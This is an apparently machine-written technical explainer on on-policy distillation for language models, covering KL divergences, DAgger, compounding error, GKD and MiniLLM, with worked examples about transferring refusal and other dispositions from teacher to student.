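# On-policy distillation: training a student model on its teacher's scores of the student's own outputs

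## Distillation and the two sources of training text

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. The student writes a response to a prompt, the teacher scores each small piece of it, and a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the student. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the response and the student learns to reproduce it. The two methods can therefore train the student on quite different text, even with the same teacher, student and prompts.

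### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

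In practice, the unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers takes 27 tokens. The prompt and the tokens written so far form the prefix, or state, from which the model predicts the next token. A complete response sampled this way is a rollout. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield many different rollouts.

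The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. In the example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, which is why the methods below can reward or penalize individual tokens. A model's output also becomes its input, so if it writes something false in the second line, it predicts the third line from a prefix that contains the falsehood.

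### From soft targets to copied text

The term distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large, compute-intensive network had learned to a small one. They argued that people too readily identify a network's knowledge with the values of its weights. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, a second network of a different shape can learn it by matching the outputs. The outputs also contain information beyond the right answer. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". They trained the student to match the full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

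Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much information the soft targets contain. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained in the usual way without regularization, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer. The student never saw a 3, yet it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected a single bias term. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits evidently carried enough information about threes for the student to recognise them.

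Distillation is more complicated for text generation, because a response is a long series of predictions. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried two versions on machine translation. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at each position in an existing translation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher first translates every sentence in the training set, and the student then trains on these translations as if they were the correct answers. Kim and Rush produced the teacher's translations with beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds.

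A single translation is a crude approximation of the range of translations the teacher could produce. In the German–English experiments, it held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The method still worked, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

Practitioners now call the second step of the sequence-level recipe supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It raises the probability of the tokens in a fixed set of responses, which may come from people or from a model. When a teacher wrote the responses, SFT is the simplest form of off-policy distillation, the general name for training a student on its teacher's text. Because this requires only the teacher's answers and not its probabilities, it has become so common that the meaning of "distillation" has shifted. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes the technical meaning,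 matching a teacher's full output distribution, from the colloquial one, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### A measure of disagreement

To match a teacher's probabilities, a training algorithm needs a number for how far away the student is. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of options c, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

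The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, with each option weighted by its probability under P. For example, if only two tokens are possible at some prefix, and the teacher P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero if and only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, and a later section explains the effects of choosing each order.

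KL divergence also connects the two kinds of distillation. SFT on many responses sampled from the teacher trains the student towards the same target as matching the teacher's probabilities on those responses. Lambert derives this by splitting the training loss into a term that depends only on the teacher, which training cannot change, and the KL divergence from teacher to student. Sampled text gives a noisier signal because each position shows only the sampled token, not the probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens.

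### Who writes, and how dense the feedback is

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own training text. A person, a program or another model then judges each response, usually giving the whole response one reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely and others less likely. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the drawback is that a single reward conveys a roughly fixed number of bits however long the response is, whereas feedback on every token conveys more bits as the response gets longer.

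Thinking Machines classifies training methods by where the training text comes from and how dense the feedback is. On-policy distillation combines student-generated text with dense feedback, which neither SFT nor reinforcement learning does.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher responses | Teacher | At every token: the token the teacher wrote |
| Matching teacher probabilities on fixed text | Teacher, or an existing corpus | At every token: the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens |
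| Reinforcement learning | Student | One reward for the whole response |
| On-policy distillation | Student | At every token: the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, or for all possible tokens |

The rollout source, meaning the model that writes the text on which the student trains, can be mixed. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set the mix with a parameter that runs from 0, where all the text comes from a fixed dataset, to 1, where the student writes all of it. Text written by the student can also become outdated as the student changes. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant in which the student writes all its rollouts once, before training begins, and trains on them throughout. By the end, the student may no longer write the way it did in those rollouts. In the stricter usage of Song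 and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, such text has become off-policy, even if the teacher scores it again.

The table omits the choice of divergence, which measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a separate setting, so any divergence can be used with any source of training text. Experimenters often change both at once by comparing SFT on the teacher's text, which amounts to minimizing forward KL, with on-policy distillation that minimizes reverse KL. If the two students then behave differently, the cause may be the text, the divergence, or both.

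On-policy distillation also has requirements that SFT lacks. The student must already write well enough for the teacher's scores of its outputs to be useful, so Agarwal and colleagues began with students that had gone through SFT. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling access to a model may not provide. Lambert points out that scoring token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens the same way.

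### One arithmetic slip under three methods

A student is asked "What is 4 + 3 × 5?", to which the answer is 19. It writes, "First add 4 and 3 to get 7. Then 7 × 5 = 35." The mistake occurs at the word "add", and the multiplication that follows is correct.

SFT trains the student on the teacher's responses rather than on the student's own attempt. If the teacher's response is "Multiply first: 3 × 5 = 15. Adding 4 gives 19", the algorithm raises the probability of each of its tokens. With enough such examples, the student may well stop making the mistake. But none of the teacher's solutions begins with "First add 4 and 3", so if the student starts that way again, it has had no training on how to continue from there, and one error can lead to another.

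Reinforcement learning gives the student's own response a reward of zero, then lowers the probability of the whole response, including the correct step 7 × 5 = 35. The reward would be zero whether the student confused the order of operations or could not multiply. The difference becomes clear only over many attempts, as responses that multiply first keep earning the reward.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes its own probability for each token the student wrote, given the text before it. Suppose that after "First" the student gave "add" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The sampled-token score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, here ln 0.02 − ln 0.60, or about −3.4, so training lowers the probability of "add" after that prefix. At the end of the response, after "7 × 5 =", the teacher gives "35" a probability of 0.99 and the student gave it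 0.97. Although 35 is the wrong answer, it scores about 0.02 and so receives no penalty, because it follows from the text before it.

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern occurs in real models. Thinking Machines gave a 4-billion-parameter student a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. A much larger teacher penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning, but not the final wrong answer.

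However, a low score does not always mark a mistake. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that some disagreements between teacher and student reflect only stylistic preferences. These disagreements are noise if the goal is correct sums, but they are part of the subject when studying whether a student picks up its teacher's habits.

### Dispositions

From here on, a disposition means a stable tendency in how a model behaves across many prompts, as distinct from what it knows or can solve. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, where they call these tendencies propensities. Their example is a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but favours one sex or age group. Its poor assignments come from bias, and more skill would not fix them. They also observe that more of a capability helps,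 while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm.

Refusing harmful requests, the first of three dispositions that recur in later sections, fits that description well. A model can refuse too rarely and help people do damage, or refuse so readily that it turns away harmless questions. Researchers often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The second disposition is following instructions, such as keeping to the length or format that a user asked for. This is partly a skill, since a model must be able to produce a format to keep to it, but a model can also lose the habit. The third is a broad tendency to give bad advice, which models can acquire from fine-tuning on narrow data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that a new prompt brings out this tendency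 more when it shares the type of task with the fine-tuning data than when it shares only the subject area.

Researchers disagree about how far language models have stable dispositions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found evidence in favour: a propensity they had estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it. *EigenBench* (2025) offers weaker support. It tested five models with each of five persona prompts and scored the combinations by having models judge one another. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. On the other side, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on a study of dozens of models. A familiar artifact from human testing is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire puts forward.

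A model's description of itself is an especially weak guide to its behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into realistic requests for advice and put them to 25 models. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive choice. Counts of what a model does, such as how often it complies with harmful requests, are therefore better evidence, although a rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold on another.

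Scoring the student's own text could carry over a teacher's dispositions better or worse than copying the teacher's text, and there are reasons to expect either. A teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests usually does so in its opening words, so its text seldom shows what to do halfway through a harmful answer. On-policy distillation can provide scores at that point if the student has already begun to comply. But a teacher that scores only the student's own tokens cannot directly reward a refusal that the student never writes, whereas training on the teacher's text can show the student a written refusal.

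## Why errors compound when the student sees only the teacher's text

The case for training a student on its own text comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying demonstrations. Some early experiments used video games. A person steers a kart around a track while a program records each screen image and the steering that went with it. The student learns to predict the steering from the image. When the student drives, it makes small errors and drifts towards the edge of the track. The person never drove there, so the demonstrations contain no images from the edge. The student therefore steers less reliably there and may drift further.

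Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the standard supervised learning assumption that a system sees the same distribution of examples in use as in training. A student that acts on its predictions breaks this assumption because each action affects what it sees next. They showed that the student's total error can then grow with the square of the task's length.

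### The quadratic bound

In text generation, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the length T is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose that each token costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a response. Suppose also that on prefixes the teacher wrote, the student picks a different token from the teacher with average probability ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

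$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the teacher always picks the same token at a given prefix. Along the teacher's response, the chance that the student would pick a different token at one or more of the T positions is at most the sum of the chances at each position, which is Tε. If the student never disagrees, it writes the same response at the same cost. If it disagrees anywhere, its cost is at most 1 per token, which adds at most T. The expected added cost is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

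How much of this cost a student really pays depends on what it does after its first slip. Take a student with a 1% chance of slipping at each token of a 100-token response. If it recovers at once, it writes one bad token on average. If it never recovers, every token from the first slip onwards is bad, so token t is good only if the student has written all t tokens without a slip, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of bad tokens is

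$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

The growth with length is easier to see at a lower slip rate. At 0.1%, a student that never recovers writes on average 4.9 bad tokens in a 100-token response and 18.8 in a 200-token response, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad tokens. For a student that recovers at once, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

For the 1% student the bound is 100, well above 37, but mistakes can indeed grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε when ε is small. At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes, fewer than 37 because a second error can cancel the first.

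### Asking the teacher about the student's states

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student trains on its choices.
2. The current student performs the task, and a program records every state it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
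4. The program adds the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. A new student trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever student did best in validation.

Early students make mistakes that lead them to states later students will not reach. The algorithm can therefore let the teacher take some of the actions in step 2 and reduce the teacher's share each round.

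DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong token can add to the total cost if the teacher writes everything after it. If the student writes the first k tokens of a response and the teacher writes the rest, raising k from 0 to T turns the teacher's response into the student's, one token at a time. Each step gives the student one more token, and the teacher still finishes the response. The step adds nothing to the cost if student and teacher agree on that token, and at most u if they disagree. If the student disagrees with the teacher at rate ε on prefixes that the student wrote, the T steps together add at most uTε.

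That argument needs a student with a low error rate on its own prefixes, which SFT does not measure. DAgger finds one through a result from online learning. In each round, the current student has a loss, namely its disagreement with the teacher on the states it has just visited. DAgger then chooses the student that would have done best on all the data so far. For losses that are strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point), this strategy has "no regret": as the rounds accumulate, the average loss of the successive students comes to be no worse than that of the best single student chosen in hindsight. At least one student does as well as the average, and its loss is exactly its error rate on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some student satisfies

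$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where ε_N is the error of the best single student on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T.

The cost therefore grows linearly with length only if the teacher can recover from a student's mistake with little added cost, and it is small only if some student can match the teacher across all the collected states. With ε_N at 1% and 100 tokens, the main term is 1 when u is 1 and 5 when u is 5. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as 100, which brings the term back to the quadratic bound. The theorem does not strictly cover language models, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

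### Exposure bias in text

SFT has the same gap between training and use as the kart. The student trains on prefixes written by the teacher, but in use it continues prefixes it wrote itself. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting decline in quality "error amplification", also commonly known as "exposure bias".

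An early remedy was scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, it replaces some tokens of the reference text with the model's own predictions, and does so more often as training goes on. But the target is still the next token of the reference. Suppose the reference reads "3 × 5 = 15. Adding 4 gives 19", and the model's prediction of 16 has replaced 15. The target is still 19, which no longer follows from the prefix. A teacher given the altered prefix can assign a high probability to 20 instead.

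On-policy distillation has such a teacher, so it resembles DAgger more closely, though it usually trains on fresh rollouts instead of keeping all the old ones. Its sampled-token form also uses less information, because it gets only the teacher's score for the student's token, while DAgger gets the action the teacher would have taken. The student has usually gone through SFT first, which corresponds to DAgger's first round.

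### When SFT avoids the quadratic cost

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound is less informative about SFT than it seems. The older analysis takes the error rate per token as given and calculates how the errors compound. Their analysis starts instead from the number of demonstrations and the loss that SFT uses, the negative log-probability of the teacher's tokens. Because log-probabilities add up over a response, minimizing this loss fits the student to the teacher's distribution of complete responses.

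Their proof for a deterministic teacher follows the probability ρ that student and teacher pick different tokens anywhere in a response. If the total reward for a response lies between 0 and R, the student's expected reward can fall short of the teacher's by at most Rρ. The crucial observation is that ρ is the same whichever of the two writes the text, because up to their first disagreement they have written the same thing. The analysis can therefore pass from the teacher's text to the student's without paying a factor of T. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound ρ after training on n responses, and the shortfall satisfies

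$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here J stands for expected reward, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The length T does not appear.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. A 1% slip rate per token means about 63% of 100-token responses contain a slip. If SFT instead reduces the share of responses with any slip to 1%, even a student that never recovers from a slip writes at most one bad token per 100-token response on average.

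The result needs several assumptions:

- The student can represent the teacher exactly, a condition known as realizability.
- One set of weights serves every position, as in a transformer, so that the number of candidate students does not grow with length.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If each token can earn its own reward, R grows with T and the shortfall grows linearly.

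Most language models sample their tokens, so a deterministic teacher is a special case. For a teacher that samples, the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than for a deterministic teacher, but it still does not depend on length if the reward range is fixed. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on these rates in every case.

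Researchers trained students to control a simulated walking figure and to play an Atari game, and found that the shortfall did not grow with episode length. It did grow in a language task where a transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the teacher, since longer bracket sequences needed a more complex network to represent them.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on mathematical tasks in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They made each teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the student's base model, which guarantees that the student can represent the teacher. SFT on the teacher's responses matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT.

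Other developers have reported gains from on-policy distillation even when teacher and student share an architecture. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer noise as an explanation. In their model, the available teacher usually follows an ideal teacher, but with probability η it draws a token from a source of noise instead. The goal is for the student to do as well as the ideal teacher. The share of teacher-written responses of T tokens that contain no noisy token is (1 − η)ᵀ. With 1% noise, this is 37% for 100 tokens but about one in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. They prove that the number of responses the student needs grows exponentially with length if it sees only the noisy teacher's responses. If the student writes the text and the teacher only labels it, the noise never enters the prefix, and the number grows polynomially. The simplest version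 of this result assumes that the developer knows the noise exactly. For unknown noise, they require a deterministic ideal teacher and limits on how strong and how concentrated the noise is.

### Students that cannot represent the teacher

A student smaller than its teacher usually cannot reproduce it exactly, and the error can then again grow with the response length, T. Rohatgi and colleagues measured the gap between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete responses using squared Hellinger distance, which is bounded. They constructed cases in which the best available student is at distance ε² from the teacher, but SFT produces one at a distance of order ε²T, up to the maximum.

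The lower bound applies to any objective that sums a loss over tokens, including the objectives of interactive imitation, so having the student write the text does not by itself prevent the error from growing. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but it requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large models.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) reply in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth comes from the choice of distance. If error is measured by the KL divergence between whole responses, training comes within a constant factor of the best student's divergence, whatever the length. The estimation error still depends on length, but more data can reduce it. However, the KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so even the best student's divergence will often grow with length.

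A limited student might also gain from interaction for a reason other than compounding error. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher may rarely write the kind of response that the student can learn, a problem that can arise even when the whole response counts as a single action and errors cannot accumulate. For example, a strong teacher might nearly always solve a problem with a compressed argument that a small student cannot follow, and almost never with the longhand method that it could. A dataset of the teacher's solutions would then contain too few longhand solutions for the student to learn from. The student's own rollouts would contain the longhand method, but this helps only if the teacher's probabilities favour good responses among those the student can write.

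Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a two-step example. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action is simple and can correct a bad first one. A student trained with SFT has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas one trained with DAgger can learn the correction instead. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* to students that model the teacher's value function, which is the expected reward from each state onwards. This function can be simpler than the teacher's behaviour. Their interactive method had its largest advantage when the student network was much less expressive than the teacher's.

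Interactive training can also select the worse of two models when the student is limited. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives an example with a good student and a bad one. The bad student often reaches a prefix that the good student would almost never reach but would handle very poorly. If training begins with the bad student's rollouts, the good student scores worse on them, and training keeps the bad one. The usual objectives of DAgger and on-policy distillation have this flaw, which the paper corrects by giving less weight to prefixes that a candidate would rarely write. The paper also gives a method for minimizing reverse KL on teacher-written text, which achieves the same optimal rate as the corrected interactive method when the teacher reveals all its probabilities. In principle, then, a developer can use reverse KL without training on student-written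 text.

Long responses also cause a problem that depends only on the divergence. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study a student that learns from several teachers, one of which can be its own starting model. Under reverse KL, the best compromise between the teachers favours prefixes after which they agree on how to continue. Over a long response, this preference can outweigh correctness and lead the student to a wrong opening.

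### Recovering from a harmful opening

For a disposition such as refusal, errors compound when the student continues from a bad start. Suppose a teacher always refuses harmful requests, while its student begins 2% of its replies with "Sure" and then complies to the end of a 200-token reply. On the teacher's refusals, the student errs only at the first token, so its average error rate is 0.02 / 200, or 0.01% per token. In its own replies, it writes an average of four complying tokens per request, which equals the quadratic bound of 200² × 0.0001. A student can therefore have a very low average error on the teacher's text and still comply with one harmful request in fifty.

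Training on the student's own text can help if the teacher, given a reply that begins with "Sure", would stop and refuse. A student that learned to stop after five tokens would write only 0.1 complying tokens per request. But a teacher that always refuses when it starts the reply itself may keep complying when given a reply that begins with "Sure". In the DAgger proof's terms, u is then large, and the teacher's scores train the student to keep complying.

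The compounding argument also depends on how harm is measured. If harm grows with the length of the answer, stopping early limits it. But if the first sentence gives away a dangerous fact, nothing that follows can undo the harm, so the student has to get the opening right. Teacher-written refusals contain many good openings, so in this case the compounding argument gives little reason to prefer student-written text.

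If the student rarely refuses, its rollouts also contain few refusals for the teacher to reward. Liu and colleagues proved a related theoretical result for the case where the teacher provides only its probability for the token written. In that case, learning from the student's rollouts can take far more data than learning from the teacher's, where each token is evidence of which tokens the teacher gives high probability.

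The quadratic and DAgger bounds hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per token, so a researcher could apply them to refusal by assigning a cost of 1 to each token that complies with a harmful request. But the bounds average over prompts like those in training. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, a student that matches its teacher on them satisfies the bounds however it responds to a harmful request.

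## Generalized knowledge distillation and the choice of divergence

A developer who trains a student on its own text must still choose how to measure the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. In generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, this choice is independent of the source of the training text.

### The GKD objective

Write p for the teacher's distribution over the next token and q for the student's. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, GKD compares the two distributions at every position and takes the average:

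$$\bar D(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y with the subscript <t is the part of the response before token t, and D is any divergence the developer likes. The training objective is a weighted average of this quantity over two kinds of text:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{fixed data}}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\,\sim\,q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big]$$

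The fixed responses may come from people or from the teacher. At each training step, the student writes a fresh batch of responses with probability λ. Otherwise the batch comes from the dataset.

The student's weights affect the second term through both the probabilities the student assigns at each prefix and the prefixes it writes. GKD's gradient includes only the effect on the probabilities. Like DAgger, GKD treats each rollout as fixed text, which according to Agarwal and colleagues makes training stable and computationally efficient.

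This simplification matters when an early token leads to disagreement between the models later. Suppose that teacher and student each begin 5% of their replies to harmful requests with "Sure", but the teacher then refuses while the student complies. GKD trains the student to refuse after "Sure" but does not directly lower the probability of "Sure", because the models agree on that token. Song and Zheng describe a counterexample of this kind, in which the token-by-token gradient contains no signal about an early decision whose effects appear only in later disagreement.

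### Which mistakes each direction penalizes

Forward KL weights the log ratios by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both minimized when the student matches its teacher exactly, but they differ in how they rank students that fall short of an exact match.

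Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The teacher refuses with probability 0.60, gives a safe answer with probability 0.39, and helps with a harmful purpose with probability 0.01. Student A almost always refuses. Student B keeps roughly the teacher's ratio of refusals to safe answers, but helps with a harmful purpose a quarter of the time.

| | Refuse | Answer safely | Comply | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
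|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Student B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Student A has the lower reverse KL, and student B has the lower forward KL. Student A almost never gives the safe answer. In reverse KL, that option has a weight of only 0.01, so it contributes 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.39), or −0.04. In forward KL, its weight is 0.39, and it contributes 1.43. Student B complies harmfully 25 times as often as the teacher, which adds 0.25 × ln 25, or 0.80, to reverse KL. In forward KL, harmful compliance has a weight of 0.01 and contributes −0.03, so forward KL penalizes B only indirectly, through the probability B has taken from the other two options.

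In this example, reverse KL therefore penalizes excessive refusal only lightly, and forward KL does the same for a high attack success rate. But reverse KL ranks A first only because the teacher gives compliance such a low probability. If the teacher refused with probability 0.55, answered safely with 0.35 and complied with 0.10, reverse KL would be 0.51 for A and 0.09 for B.

The asymmetry also applies to a teacher's faults. If a teacher gives bad advice in 2% of its replies, a student that never does but otherwise matches the teacher has a reverse KL of about 0.02 and an infinite forward KL. A student too limited to reproduce everything can therefore drop a rare behavior, good or bad, with little increase in reverse KL.

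Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In the usual illustration, the teacher's distribution has two separate peaks and the student can form only one bell curve. Minimizing forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks and puts much of its probability in the valley between them, where the teacher puts little. Minimizing reverse KL produces a narrow curve near one peak. In Song and Zheng's version, the peaks are equally high and equally good solutions, so the objective does not determine which one the student learns.

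### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) lies between the two directions. It compares each model with a mixture m of both:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \beta p + (1-\beta) q$$

As β approaches 0, the mixture approaches the student's distribution, and JSD divided by β approaches forward KL. As β approaches 1, JSD divided by 1 − β approaches reverse KL. The divisions are needed because JSD approaches 0 at both ends.

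Unlike either KL divergence, JSD has a maximum. The mixture gives every token at least β times the teacher's probability, so the ratio p/m cannot exceed 1/β, and q/m is limited in the same way. For β = 0.5, JSD is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. In the three-option example, this setting gives 0.14 for A and 0.08 for B, so it ranks B as closer to the teacher, as forward KL does. At β = 0.9 the two values are almost equal, with A slightly lower at 0.0413 against 0.0418 for B.

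### Early experiments with GKD

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. These models are very small by current standards. The researchers tried forward KL, reverse KL and three JSD settings, with λ at 0, 0.5 and 1.

On summaries of news articles, students trained on their own text did better than students trained on fixed text. The smallest student trained this way, using 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries, beat the same model trained to match the teacher's probabilities on all the human-written summaries. The divergence made little difference when the student always generated the most probable token. When tokens were sampled at random, reverse KL and JSD with β = 0.9 did best, and forward KL did poorly. This is consistent with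 forward KL leaving too much probability on unlikely tokens, which only random sampling draws. However, for these tests the researchers had also sharpened the teacher's distribution during training, concentrating it on its top tokens. The summaries also became less varied as the objective moved from forward towards reverse KL.

In English–German translation, the teacher scored 28 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the two students tested started at 25.58 and 26.98. JSD gave larger gains than either KL divergence, though its advantage was smaller for the larger student. Training only on student-written text again worked best.

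The arithmetic experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The teacher solved 27.9% and the 250-million-parameter student 10.2%. Training only on student-written solutions generally produced better students than training on fixed solutions or a mix of the two, and accuracy rose with λ once at least a quarter of the text came from the student. The main comparison used forward KL on student-written text and reverse KL on fixed text, the opposite of today's usual pairings.

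In a self-distillation experiment on GSM8K, the teacher and student had the same architecture and size. The teacher had gone through SFT on GSM8K and solved 20.5% of the problems, while the student started at 14.4%. The distilled students outperformed the teacher, and those trained on their own text did best. The gains from student-written text therefore do not require a larger teacher.

Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. On GSM8K, training on text the student generated took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation as training on a fixed dataset.

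The instruction-tuning experiment comes closest to studying a disposition. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher on 5.36 million examples from 62 language tasks, then tested the students on exam questions and reasoning problems from outside that set. On-policy distillation with reverse KL did best, well ahead of forward KL. They suggest that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the main intent of an instruction. The tests measured accuracy, so they would not show whether a student kept to a requested length or format.

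Because GKD needs only the student's rollouts, a developer can also add a reward to the objective. For summarization, the researchers rewarded summaries that followed from the source article. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's. Distillation alone might not have achieved this, because the teacher invents facts too.

### Reverse KL over whole responses: MiniLLM

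Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued that forward KL makes a small student give substantial probability to text that its teacher would almost never produce. They proposed to minimize the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete responses. Unlike GKD, their gradient takes account of how the weights affect which prefixes the student writes:

$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R_t-1)\,\nabla\ln q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\ln\frac{p(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}{q(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}$$

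This is a policy gradient, the standard way in reinforcement learning to improve a model from its own samples. R_t is the sum of the sampled-token scores from token t to the end of the response. Scores before token t are left out because the choice at t cannot affect them, and the −1 has no effect on average. In the earlier example, R_t for "Sure" includes the low scores of the complying tokens that follow, so this gradient does lower the probability of "Sure".

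The plain policy gradient trained poorly, and Gu and colleagues added several devices:

- **Single-step decomposition.** R_t sums many random scores and therefore varies a great deal between rollouts. The algorithm separates out the score at the current position and computes its average exactly, over the whole vocabulary. Only the later scores remain subject to chance.
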